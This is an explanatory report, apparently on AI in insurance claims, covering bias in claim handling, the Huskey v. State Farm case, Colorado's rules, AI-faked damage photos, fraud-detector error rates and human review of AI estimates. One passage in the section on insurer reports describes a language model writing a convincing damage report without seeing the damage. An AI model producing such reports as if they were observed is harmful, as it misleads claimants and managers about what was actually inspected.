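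The objection is partly reasonable, because a data scientist might call a model biased for flagging more claims from one group than another, while insurance law may permit the difference. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, suggested writing "unfair discrimination" instead. That term already has a legal meaning, so it would have answered Klarkowski's stated complaint, but regulators were uncomfortable with it too. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, preferred to delete "bias" because "we don't really have agreement on what it is", and doubted that regulators could yet identify some unintentional effects. The committee sent the bulletin forward, with Iowa abstaining.

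According to Hilton (2026), in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, the adopted bulletin deliberately leaves bias undefined and focuses on "adverse consumer outcomes" that violate existing insurance standards. This keeps the bulletin close to the law, but it gives insurers no guidance on how large a difference in delays between two groups is too large.

### How unequal treatment can enter a claim

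None of the routes below requires anyone to tell the software a claimant's race.

Local prices are the simplest source of unfair discrimination in claim amounts. If an insurer's labour rate is too low in an area where most residents are Black, Black drivers bear most of the shortfall. Total-loss valuations can have the same effect because they also depend on local prices.

Photographs can also lead to differences in claim amounts and delays. Someone with an old phone who parks on a dark street will probably send worse pictures than someone with a new phone and a driveway. The image model may then miss damage, or the insurer may send the claim to an appraiser, who could produce a better estimate but takes longer.

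A model can also learn from unequal payments in the past. If adjusters paid more to people who argued or hired a lawyer, a model trained on those settlements may treat the smaller payments as the correct value of the damage. Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) describes a well-known example from medicine, in which many hospitals used an algorithm trained on past health spending to decide which patients needed care. Black patients had less money to spend, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

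Fraud and complexity scores affect how long a claim takes more than how much is paid, at least at first, because a high score can lead to document requests and extra inspections. The scores may use inputs that only look neutral. A presenter at an NAIC meeting gave the example of speeding tickets, which may be more common in one community because police patrol it more heavily, and said that a mathematical analysis of the data wouldn't reveal this (Hilton).

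### Equal errors but unequal investigations

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups of ZIP codes (US postcodes). Its tool underestimates repair costs by 5% in both groups. The insurer uses a fraud score to select claims for investigation, which leads it to investigate 10% of claims from the first group and 6% from the second.

An AI tool that underestimates repair costs by the same percentage for every group may still reduce some groups' payments by a larger percentage, because the insurer subtracts a deductible. With a $1,000 deductible, a 5% underestimate costs the claimant 6% of the payment on a $6,000 repair but 7.5% on a $3,000 one. If one group's cars are cheaper to repair, their owners therefore lose a larger share of what the insurer owes them.

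Whether the investigations are unfair discrimination depends first on whether the claims are alike. If fraud is equally common in both groups, the insurer is treating similar claims differently without an obvious reason. If fraud is more common in the first group, the insurer has a reason, though honest claimants in that group wait longer because some of their neighbours commit fraud. A law like the Illinois provision also applies only if the difference is because of race or another listed characteristic, and ZIP code isn't one of them.

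Disparate impact depends on who lives in those ZIP codes. Suppose Black policyholders file 60% of the claims in the first group and 10% in the second, and the insurer investigates all claimants within a group at the same rate.

| | Claims by Black policyholders | Investigated | Claims by others | Investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Second group | 1,000 | 60 | 9,000 | 540 |
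| **Total** | **7,000** | **660 (9.4%)** | **13,000** | **940 (7.2%)** |

The gap by race is 2.2 percentage points, a little over half the gap between the ZIP codes. It could support a disparate-impact claim, because there is a statistical difference, a specific policy (the fraud score) and a plausible cause. The insurer would reply that the score catches fraud. One way to test this is to remove location from the score and see whether investigators still find as much fraud.

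The insurer's own records may be misleading, though. Suppose 2% of claims in both groups are fraudulent, and investigators pick claims at random within each group and detect every fraud they investigate. They will find 20 frauds in 1,000 investigations in the first group and 12 in 600 in the second. A model that treats every uninvestigated claim as honest would predict that fraud is two-thirds more common in the first group and direct even more investigations there. The Consumer Federation of America (2022) warned regulators about this feedback loop, in which biased source data directs investigations to certain communities and the results reinforce the bias. An insurer can break the loop by investigating a small random sample of claims in every area and comparing the share found to be fraudulent, which in this example is 2% in both groups.

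### Huskey v. State Farm

The most detailed public evidence on unequal claims handling comes from a lawsuit against State Farm in Illinois. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, filed a claim in June 2021 for hail damage to her roof. State Farm's adjuster visited two months after the storm and declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after the claim, State Farm agreed to pay only for interior repairs.

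In March 2022, a storm tore the roof membrane off four attached townhomes in Evanston. Riian Wynn, a Black homeowner, and a white neighbour, both insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says State Farm demanded documents and inspections that it did not ask of the neighbour, took about three months longer and covered less of the repairs. Wynn's claim took more than eight months and at least 50 interactions with State Farm employees.

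Huskey and Wynn blame software that sorts claims by likelihood of fraud or by complexity. They cite a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states.

| | White | Black | Chance of a gap this large at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Had to send extra material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

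The paperwork result is the strongest. If the 151 Black respondents were a random sample and all had made a claim, the margin of error would be about 9 points on the 18-point gap in paperwork and about 8 points on the 9-point gap in speed. The true gap in speed could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The result for interactions is weaker still, and its categories overlap because someone with exactly three interactions fits both the reported answer and the other one, "one-to-three".

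This kind of survey can detect a gap but can't show what caused it. Black and white respondents may have had different kinds of damage, older or newer roofs, or claims from different storms. Even if none of these differences explains the gap, human adjusters could have caused it without an algorithm. The survey also asked about the final outcome of each claim, but the three gaps that Huskey and Wynn report all concern time and effort. They write that Black policyholders do more work "just to get the same pay out".

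State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. It criticised the survey's response categories and the possible lack of controls for factors other than race, and argued that the Fair Housing Act didn't cover these claims. It also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which generally stops federal laws from overriding state insurance regulation unless they specifically concern insurance. If the case goes further, State Farm plans to argue that its practices have a sufficient business justification.

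In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let one part of the case continue. Kendall held that handling claims can count as a service connected to the sale of a home, because lenders require homeowners insurance, but acknowledged that the regional appeals court had not yet applied the law this way. The survey was good enough for this stage, when a judge has to accept the allegations as true, and nothing indicated whether it controlled for other factors. Kendall saw no conflict with Illinois law, which also bans racial discrimination by insurers, but allowed State Farm to raise the McCarran-Ferguson defence again later. The judge dismissed two other Fair Housing Act claims and, because Huskey was no longer a customer, also dismissed the request for an order changing State Farm's practices.

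The case has since moved slowly. At a hearing in February 2024, the homeowners didn't know whether the sorting tools existed, and Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. Harjani limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to identifying and examining the tools, and left the claims data for a second phase (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*). In January 2025, another judge granted State Farm a protective order and largely denied the homeowners' request for more material, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). Starting with the tools makes sense as a way to limit costs, but the claims data would be much more informative than the survey, because it should show each person's type of damage and how long each step took.

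Evidence-gathering was still under way in February 2026, and no court had certified a class. Private cases like this one may matter more than usual for now. Bains, a former Biden administration official, told Bloomberg Law that the Trump administration seemed unlikely to bring civil rights cases over race and gender discrimination by AI (*AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*).

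### Other evidence, and what it says about amounts

Regulators and consumer groups have raised similar concerns about investigations. The California Department of Insurance (2022) said it was investigating allegations that insurers unfairly flagged claims from certain inner-city ZIP codes for their fraud investigators. Many of the claimants allegedly then received nothing or a low offer. The Consumer Federation of America cites a *New York Times* report that weekly meetings at State Farm included reminders for investigators to concentrate on "inner city" neighbourhoods. Neither account measures how much fraud occurred in those areas. Both suggest that people can create a pattern of uneven scrutiny before any model learns it.

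There is much less evidence on claim amounts. Wynn alleges receiving less coverage than one neighbour, and California described allegations of low offers. These are reasons to investigate, but they don't show how much less any group received for the same damage. A proper comparison would need independent reinspections, since two groups can receive different average payments because their cars or houses differ.

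In 2019, California's regulator found "wide socioeconomic disparities" in the group discounts that car insurers offered, with drivers in poorer ZIP codes and larger communities of colour doing worse (PropertyCasualty360's *California insurance commissioner sees disturbing disparities in auto insurance discounts* (2019)). Those discounts affect what people pay for insurance, so the disparities don't show how an insurer treats the same people after a crash.

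### Testing for racial gaps when the insurer has no record of race

An insurer that wants to compare claimants by race often has to estimate it. (Huskey and Wynn allege that State Farm's customer data already includes race, in which case it could skip this step.) A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. Census data gives the racial breakdown of people with each surname and the share of each racial group living in each neighbourhood. For each race, the analyst multiplies two numbers:

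share of people with that surname who belong to the race × share of that race's population who live in the neighbourhood

Dividing each result by the total for all races turns it into a probability. Suppose there are only two groups and a surname is equally common among Black and white people. The claimant's neighbourhood is home to 8 of every 100,000 Black residents of the country and 2 of every 100,000 white residents. The probability that the claimant is Black is:

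(0.5 × 8) ÷ (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 80%

The analyst can then count this person as 80% of a Black claimant and 20% of a white one when averaging delays, investigations or errors. Alternatively, the analyst can label each person with their most likely race, which is simpler but ignores the uncertainty.

Assigning people to the wrong group can hide part of a gap between groups. If 20% of the people in each labelled group actually belonged to the other, the YouGov survey's 18-point gap in paperwork would appear as about 11 points (60.4% against 49.6%).

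They can also exaggerate one. In the ZIP code example, an analyst who used only addresses would label everyone in the first group Black and everyone in the second white. The investigation rates would be 10% for people labeled Black and 6% for people labeled white, a gap of 4 points when the real one is 2.2. Using probabilities avoids this mistake only because the insurer in the example investigates everyone within a group of ZIP codes at the same rate.

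Suppose it instead investigated 12% of Black claimants and 7% of others in the first group, and 15% and 5% in the second. The overall rates would still be 10% and 6%, so a method based only on addresses would still give a gap of 2.2 points, although the real gap would be 6.8. This is a serious weakness because the method could miss what Wynn alleges, that next-door neighbours are treated differently. Surnames help to distinguish neighbours by race, but many are common among both Black and white Americans.

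The next step is to compare similar claims. An analyst might match claims by type of damage, date of the storm, age of the roof and policy terms, or use a regression to adjust for these factors. These adjustments answer State Farm's main criticism of the survey. However, adjusting for the wrong factors can make a real gap disappear. If the analyst compares only claims with the same fraud score, the comparison won't show whether the score itself is higher for Black claimants. Using the insurer's own estimate as the size of the loss would hide a tendency to underestimate one group's damage. A sensible approach is to publish the gap before and after each adjustment and explain why each factor is legitimate.

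Testing amounts also takes a larger sample than testing overall accuracy. With the $800 standard deviation from the earlier reinspection example and 400 reinspected claims in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is:

1.96 × $800 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ $111

A real difference of $150 would exceed the margin of error. But if 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured difference would shrink to about $90 and could easily look like chance. The insurer would need more than 600 reinspections in each group for a difference of $90 to exceed the margin of error. Asking a sample of claimants to state their race voluntarily would avoid the labelling problem, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

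### Colorado's law and Regulation 10-1-1

Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bans unfair discrimination by insurers in any "insurance practice", a term that expressly includes claims management. The definition in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) resembles disparate impact and doesn't mention intent. It covers the use of outside consumer data, or a model built on such data, when three conditions hold:

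- The data or model correlates with race or another protected characteristic.
- Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
- The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice".

In the ZIP code example, the outcome would probably depend on the third condition. If fraud were equally common everywhere, the extra investigations would have no reasonable connection to it. If it were more common in the first group, the insurer could defend at least some of the gap, but the statute doesn't quantify how much.

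The law therefore covers claims. However, it doesn't prohibit "longstanding and well-established common industry practices in settling claims" or require insurers to test them, unless they form part of the testing of a model that also uses outside consumer data. An insurer could argue that this exception includes a price list or a standard depreciation table.

Regulation 10-1-1, which sets out what insurers must do, originally applied only to life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car and health insurers from October 15, 2025. It doesn't cover home insurance, so a Colorado homeowner in Huskey's position would have to rely on the statute.

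Even for car claims, the regulation applies only to outside consumer data and to algorithms and models that use it. Its examples of such data include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits and telematics (driving data from a device or app). A fraud score that uses credit history would clearly be covered. A photo tool that uses only the claimant's pictures and a parts database probably wouldn't be, although it affects the payment more directly. Total-loss software is harder to classify because it uses both advertised car prices, which aren't data about consumers, and location, which is among the regulation's examples.

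A car insurer that uses a covered model must have a system for detecting and correcting unfair discrimination by race, and its board or a board committee must oversee that system. The insurer has to keep an inventory of its models and their versions, and monitor the models for drift. It remains responsible for tools it gets from vendors. Its complaints process has to give people enough information to take "meaningful action" after an adverse decision, which could help a driver whose claim is delayed by an investigation. From July 1, 2026, car insurers have to file an annual compliance report of no more than ten pages, which an officer must sign.

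Colorado still hasn't adopted the tests for discrimination that the regulation refers to. Its 2023 draft for life insurers covered estimating race and ethnicity and then testing application approvals, premiums and individual variables (Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*). Those tests concern who gets cover and at what price, so they would need substantial changes to measure claim delays or underpayments. In June 2026, the state reissued a bulletin confirming that insurers don't have to describe any such tests in their annual reports until the state adopts rules for them, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. A car insurer can therefore comply with the reporting rules without publishing or filing any figures on how long Black and white claimants wait.

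Other rules may eventually add to this. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports a December 2026 proposal that would cover claims directly. Colorado also replaced its separate general AI law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)).

If Colorado adopts tests for claims, policyholders may not see the results. Under the insurance statute, the documents that insurers give the regulator are confidential and cannot be used as evidence in private lawsuits. The regulator can publish combined or anonymised data and use the documents in its own cases. A driver suing over a delay would have to get the evidence from the insurer, as Huskey and Wynn have been trying to do.

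## False images, false accusations and the fraud checks between them

A fraud score ranks a whole claim, but an insurer also has to decide whether to believe the photographs and invoices that come with it. This has become harder because, as *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* points out, someone can now make an undamaged car look realistically damaged without professional editing skills. Insurers need to check enough to avoid paying for damage that never happened, but overly aggressive checks will lead them to accuse honest customers.

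### Kinds of deception

The simplest method is to reuse a genuine photograph. *The White Lie Effect*, a statement from the British insurer Admiral, lists a claim that included pictures of damaged luggage from the internet. In another claim, the same damaged car appeared with a different number plate so that someone could claim for it twice.

Fraudsters can add false damage to a real photograph. Allianz UK (2026) describes a claim made in the name of a van owner who hadn't had an accident. The fraudsters had copied a picture of the van from the owner's business page on social media and edited in a crack on the bumper. They also sent a false repair invoice for about £1,000.

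Some images are entirely artificial. A Norwegian insurer received an AI-generated photograph of glasses with three arms, according to VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's audit of published cases and statistics. A generated picture of water damage in Belgium had an extra window. These cases probably became public because their mistakes were so obvious, so they give little idea of how good the undetected fakes are.

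Fake images often come with forged documents. Allianz UK received an £80,000 claim for a flooded kitchen, supported by fake repair invoices and a photograph in which the reflections in the water didn't match the cabinets. Its investigators found that the kitchen had never flooded.

A claimant can commit fraud with unedited photographs of real damage from an earlier event. Verbond van Verzekeraars (2025), the Dutch insurers' association, reports a €500 claim for a broken television in which a clock in the photographs showed a date before the policy began. Even a perfect detector of AI images would have passed these photographs, because they were genuine.

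### Why remote settlement is more exposed

An appraiser inspecting a damaged car in person can see that the damage exists, on that car, in that place and on that day. VentaVid notes that nobody thought of the inspection as a fraud check, because that wasn't its purpose. A photograph alone doesn't establish any of those facts. Photo estimates made up 26.4% of repairable US car claims in 2025, up from about 22% in 2021.

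Car insurance still has some protection, because insurers often send the driver to a particular garage, where a mechanic would notice if there was nothing to repair. In an interview published by Verbond van Verzekeraars, a fraud specialist contrasts this with travel and home contents insurance, where a photograph or receipt is sometimes enough. A car owner who takes cash instead of a repair may also avoid the garage. With straight-through processing, a claim may go through without anyone looking at the evidence, particularly if it is below the insurer's approval threshold.

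### How much fraud insurers have measured

VentaVid looked in 18 countries for a published measurement of the share of claim photographs that are AI-generated or edited, and found none. It traced the widely repeated figure that 20–30% of claims contain AI-altered media through two companies' blog posts to a Shift Technology publication that is no longer available, and found no sample or method behind it.

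The best measurement covers only reused images. In 2023, Verisk found 1,967 duplicates among 768,000 claim images, or 0.26%. Insurers had paid about $5.3 million on the claims linked to those duplicates. One photograph appeared in 44 claims. Verisk sells image-checking services and didn't publish how it chose the sample. The 0.26% isn't a fraud rate, because it leaves out every fake that appeared only once and may include innocent duplicates.

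Totals for fraud of every kind are easier to find. Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* gives the Association of British Insurers (ABI) figures. Aviva (2026) reports its own, and Simms (2026) covers Zurich's British business in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*. The Polish Chamber of Insurance publishes a national total. VentaVid is the source for the Dutch and Italian figures below, the definitions for Britain and the Polish share of attempted fraud.

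| | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| British insurers (ABI), 2025 | 93,900 claims, £1.34 billion | Claims that insurers judged more likely than not to be fraudulent and acted on. The money is the amount claimed. |
| Aviva, 2025 | 18,400 claims, £233 million | "Suspect" claims, including those at its Direct Line brands |
| Allianz UK, 2025 | 34,200 cases, nearly £174 million | "Insurance fraud cases", a label that could include false applications |
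| Admiral, 2025 | £86.8 million | Detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims |
| Zurich UK, 12 months reported in November 2026 | 4,359 claims, £109.3 million | Detected fraud in casualty, motor and property claims |
| Dutch insurers, 2024 | 9,070 cases, €95.6 million | Fraud established by investigation, including false applications. The money is what insurers avoided paying. |
| Polish insurers, 2025 | Nearly PLN 800 million | Attempted and completed fraud. Attempts make up 88.3% of the value. |
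| Italian motor liability insurers, 2024 | 613,728 claims | Claims with at least one warning sign on a regulator's list |

None of these figures separates AI images from other fraud. The number of cases the ABI counted fell by 2.7% in 2025 while their value rose by 14%, which doesn't suggest a large increase in small claims with fake photographs, unless insurers are missing them. The largest category was exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases. In these cases the insurer has to decide what the damage was worth and whether the claimant deliberately inflated the claim. If the insurer's estimate is too low, an honest claim can look exaggerated.

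Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Admiral's total rose 71% in a year, which the company attributes partly to better detection. A City of London Police officer said insurers detect more than 250 fraudulent claims a day, but that figure matches the ABI's annual total divided by 365, so it is probably not separate evidence.

Italy is the clearest example of how much fraud figures depend on the definition of fraud. There, 613,728 claims had a warning sign, or 24.4% of all motor liability claims. Insurers investigated 292,170 of them and filed 2,938 criminal complaints. Courts recorded 29 convictions that year, some probably for older claims, equal to about 0.001% of all motor liability claims. Neither percentage is the fraud rate, because a warning sign is only a reason to investigate and a conviction requires criminal proof.

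*How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud* (Hever, 2026) puts annual US losses from insurance fraud at about $308 billion. VentaVid traces that figure to a percentage that claims adjusters gave in interviews in the late 1980s, which a campaign group later applied to a more recent figure for total losses.

People can also misdescribe fraud figures when they repeat them. In 2024, Allianz UK reported that cases involving photo-editing apps rose 300% between 2021/22 and 2022/23. Others have since described this as a rise in deepfakes. The cracked van in a 2026 warning about AI seems to be the example Allianz published with that figure, so it isn't evidence of a new trend.

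Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 US claims professionals, and 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. Someone who had seen one doctored receipt would count the same as someone who saw them every day. Of the 1,000 consumers surveyed, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to strengthen a claim, though this only measures what people say they might do.

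### The defences, and where each one fails

An insurer can require claimants to take photographs inside its own app, which records the time and place and doesn't accept older pictures from the phone. This should work well against images copied from the internet. But it can't show when the damage happened, so the owner of the Dutch television could have photographed it in the app after buying the policy.

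Live video gives the insurer more control because an adjuster can tell the claimant where to point the camera. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, recommends live video and suggests asking for photographs from several angles with an object for scale. Both take longer for honest claimants, and a video call needs a good connection.

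Metadata is the information stored with an image, such as the date and the camera used. VentaVid cites a detection company's account of altered bumper photographs with timestamps from years before the supposed collision. Such a contradiction is useful evidence, though a camera's clock can be wrong. Missing metadata is much weaker evidence, because ordinary handling of a file can remove it. Milliman's *Accidents that never happened* (2025), a consulting firm's study of AI and motor fraud, warns that dishonest claimants can easily bypass metadata checks.

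Duplicate search compares a new photograph with those from earlier claims. A match gives the reviewer two files to compare, which is much easier to assess than an unexplained score. Some matches will be innocent, for example when both drivers in a crash send their insurers the same picture. The search won't find a fake that nobody has used before. It also covers only the images in its database, and just 27% of the professionals in Verisk's survey thought insurers' sharing of suspicious media was strong and highly effective.

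A forensic classifier is a model trained to distinguish real images from edited or generated ones. It learns from the traces that particular generators leave, so it can do much worse on images from a generator that wasn't in its training data. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025), a research project on detectors that work across generators, has an AI model look for clues such as distorted faces, defective text, inconsistent shadows and errors in perspective. A close-up of a dented door may offer fewer of these clues, because it may contain no face or text and very little background.

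Milliman tested how well people and software could detect AI-generated damage photographs. People were right only about 50% of the time, and even experienced professionals did no better than chance. Off-the-shelf software gave mixed results, and advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. Before buying a detector, an insurer should test it on damage photographs from generators released after the detector was trained, since results on familiar generators could greatly overstate its accuracy. The insurer should also check where the images go, because many online tools require it to upload customers' data.

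Signed provenance is meant to establish where a real image came from. The camera or app attaches a digital signature when it takes the picture, and software can later check whether anyone has changed the file. An insurer's own app could sign every photograph it takes. A missing signature on a picture from elsewhere isn't suspicious if most honest claimants' photographs don't have one either. A valid signature doesn't show what caused the damage or when it happened.

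Random physical inspection is the most expensive defence, but an insurer can use the same visits to check its estimates and to measure how common deception is. If inspectors visit 1,000 randomly chosen claimants and find that 20 claims are false, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. However, an inspector may be unable to tell whether a dent is a month or a year old.

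### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with good accuracy figures can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags, because honest claims greatly outnumber false ones. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% contain a manipulated image. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,800 claims correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so about 73% of the flagged claims contain no manipulated image.

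| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **98,000** | **100,000** |

The share of flags that are right is:

1,800 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 27%

Almost three-quarters of the flagged claimants are therefore honest. A manager who hears that the detector "catches 90% of fakes" could easily assume that a flagged claim is 90% likely to be fake.

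The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of claims that are manipulated, which nobody has published. If 0.5% of claims were manipulated instead of 2%, only about 8% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than catching the last few fakes does. With 2% of claims manipulated, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make about 65% of flags correct. If a new image generator cut the detection rate from 90% to 60% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, only about 20% of flags would be correct, and 800 manipulated claims would get through instead of 200.

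An insurer also needs to know whether a vendor's error rate applies to each claim or each image. Suppose a claim has ten photographs and the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest claim receives at least one flag is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Related errors would lower that figure, but it could still be far above 5%.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it uses different evidence. Suppose the insurer asks all 6,700 flagged claimants for a live video inspection, which also catches 90% of the manipulated claims and wrongly fails 5% of the honest ones. That leaves 1,620 manipulated claims and 245 honest ones, so about 87% of the claims still flagged are manipulated. The specialist interviewed by Verbond van Verzekeraars called a human in the loop "essential" and wanted people to make the final decision. But given Milliman's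 results, a person who only looks at the same photograph again is unlikely to improve the decision much.

### What an insurer should do with a flag

If only 27% of flags are right, a flag is a good reason to ask for more evidence but not to refuse a claim. The insurer should still pay any part that isn't in doubt. For example, if it suspects someone added a scratch to the door but a mechanic has confirmed the broken bumper, it can pay for the bumper while it checks the door.

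Proving that someone edited an image doesn't prove fraud. Brightening a dark photograph of a real dent alters the file but doesn't misrepresent the loss. In Verisk's survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, while 15% thought it acceptable to exaggerate the damage. More than half of the insurance professionals surveyed believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter evidence don't realise it may count as fraud.

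Many US property policies allow the insurer to refuse the entire claim if the policyholder intentionally misrepresented an important fact. Debevoise advises insurers to consider whether they can prove intent rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate, and warns that wrongly rejecting claims can lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Insurers often pay the undisputed amount and deny the inflated part when the proof isn't definitive, but may reject the whole claim when the evidence of fraud is strong. In Britain, Aviva says it has rejected entire home claims after finding they were exaggerated.

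The effects of a mistaken fraud accusation can last much longer than one claim. Admiral warns that people caught committing fraud in Britain risk being put on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it extremely difficult to get insurance. Insurers should therefore need stronger evidence to report someone than to delay a payment. Verbond van Verzekeraars reports that complaints about the Dutch register led to four removals and one shortened listing, while seven listings stayed unchanged. Those numbers are too small to give an error rate, but the corrections show that people need a way to appeal.

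Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, is concerned that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*). In Verisk's survey, 36% of consumers worried that an insurer would deny a legitimate claim after mistakenly flagging the evidence, a concern second only to higher premiums.

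An insurer that holds up a claim should tell the claimant which photograph or document it doubts and why. A claimant who is told only that the claim is "under review" can't explain, for example, that a picture's date is earlier than the accident because the camera's clock was wrong. The insurer should also say how long the check will take, what the claimant can send (such as the original file or a receipt), and how to ask for an inspection or a new decision by a person who hasn't already judged the claim.

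Detailed explanations could help dishonest claimants learn what the software detects, but the insurer can avoid most of this risk by explaining the problem with the evidence without describing how the detector works. It may also have to withhold some details during a criminal investigation, but that wouldn't justify giving no explanation in ordinary cases. The insurer should record the outcome of each flag and compare the results between groups of customers, or it won't know how many honest people it is delaying.

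### Fraud by repairers and insiders

Checks on claimants' photographs can miss fraud by the people who prepare or pay claims. VentaVid cites a case where an appraiser used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years, leading to more than $1 million in payments. Duplicate search is well suited to finding this if the insurer also runs it on photographs from its own appraisers and contractors.

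Inflated repair costs are harder to detect because the photographs may be real. Aviva reports a growing number of claims in which a few dishonest loss assessors, who handle claims for policyholders, inflated repair costs, contents values and the scope of work. Checking for this requires comparing the proposed work with the actual damage, since a high estimate alone isn't evidence of fraud.

Other schemes are easier to trace through bank records than through images. City of London Police report that a company called ACG funded 39 cases for Tyre Boys Ltd in 2015 and 2016, worth about £275,500 in total. Insurers flagged some of the claims as fraudulent and refused to pay the invoices, which left ACG with the loss. Investigators used banking records to trace the money to the defendants.

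In another case from City of London Police, a former marine insurance claims handler went to prison after diverting hundreds of thousands of pounds and nearly $4 million in insurance payments to accounts the handler controlled. An insurer can reduce this risk, which image detectors do not address, by requiring a second person to approve changes to bank details and by confirming with some policyholders that they received the money. Automated payment makes these controls more important, because an employee who can change payment details or approval rules may be able to affect many claims at once.

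### Reports that insurers write with AI

Claimants can have similar doubts about an insurer's documents. The test by Hogale and colleagues showed that a language model can write a convincing damage report without seeing the damage. If such a report entered a claim file, a reader could mistake it for an account of what an adjuster saw, even if the insurer did not intend to deceive anyone.

An omission can do as much harm. If an AI summary leaves out a stain that the adjuster recorded, a manager who reads only the summary may approve too small a payment. The insurer should therefore keep the adjuster's notes and the original photographs, including any that its software has cropped or sharpened. It should also state in the report which parts AI wrote, who checked them, and whether anyone visited the property. A claimant who disputes the report should be able to see the original evidence, just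 as the insurer can ask for the original file of a suspicious photograph.

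## When adjusters may change the figure, and whether they do

When an insurer says a person checked its AI's work, the adjuster may have inspected the damage and written a new estimate, or may have clicked "approve" after ten seconds. The important questions for the claimant are whether the adjuster could change the figure and whether adjusters ever do.

### Override, sign-off, sampling and appeal

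A person overrides a tool by changing or rejecting the figure it produced. Suppose the software prices the cracked bumper from the earlier example at $1,080, and an appraiser notices that the car has a parking sensor and adds $250 to recalibrate it. That override raises the offer to $1,330 before the insurer pays.

Insurers also use other checks, which are easy to mistake for overrides:

- **Sign-off** means that a person approves the figure. If the appraiser signs off on $1,080, the file shows that someone could have objected, but not whether they looked for the missing calibration.
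- **Sampling after payment**, such as the random reinspections described earlier, does nothing for most of the people who received a wrong amount.
- **Appeal by the claimant** includes complaints, lawsuits and the appraisal clause. It depends on the claimant suspecting that the figure is wrong.

Some reviews happen only after the insurer has closed the claim. Insurance Journal's *State Farm's $47.86M Oklahoma Settlement May Include Partially Paid Claims* (2026) reports that wind and hail claims for roof damage that State Farm closed without payment may be eligible for independent review under the settlement. Such a review can still get money to a homeowner, but an adjuster's override would have done so earlier.

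### What a reviewer needs

In the August 2026 talk to state regulators, AM Best's Imsirovic said that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question a result, according to the NAIC's minutes. A reviewer also needs to know that using this authority won't harm their career.

The information should include the original photographs and every line of the estimate. An appraiser who sees only "$1,080" cannot tell that the calibration is missing.

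It is hard to judge from outside how much time adjusters have for each claim. State Farm handles nearly 11 million claims a year with about 30,000 claims staff, or about 367 claims per employee, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026). Allstate's average is 365, based on the 8.4 million claims and 23,000 staff its chief claims officer reported in *Written Testimony of Michael Fiato* (2025). These averages include employees who don't handle claims directly, and they combine quick claims, such as a broken windscreen, with much slower ones, such as a burnt house.

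State Farm plans to enlarge its claims workforce by about 10% through 2027, and to hire about 5,500 people in total, including replacements for people who leave. If the number of claims stayed the same, the average per employee would fall to about 333. But the company is hiring partly because it is growing, so the real reduction may be smaller. The plan suggests that State Farm doesn't expect software to replace most of its adjusters soon, but it doesn't show how much time adjusters will get to check the software's figures.

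Authority means the adjuster can change the payment, or at least stop it while someone else decides. This power can still be useful when the adjuster needs a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

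Adjusters can face informal penalties for correcting an estimate. If a manager ranks adjusters by how many claims they close each day, an adjuster who spends half an hour on a correction drops in the ranking, even if nobody objects to the correction.

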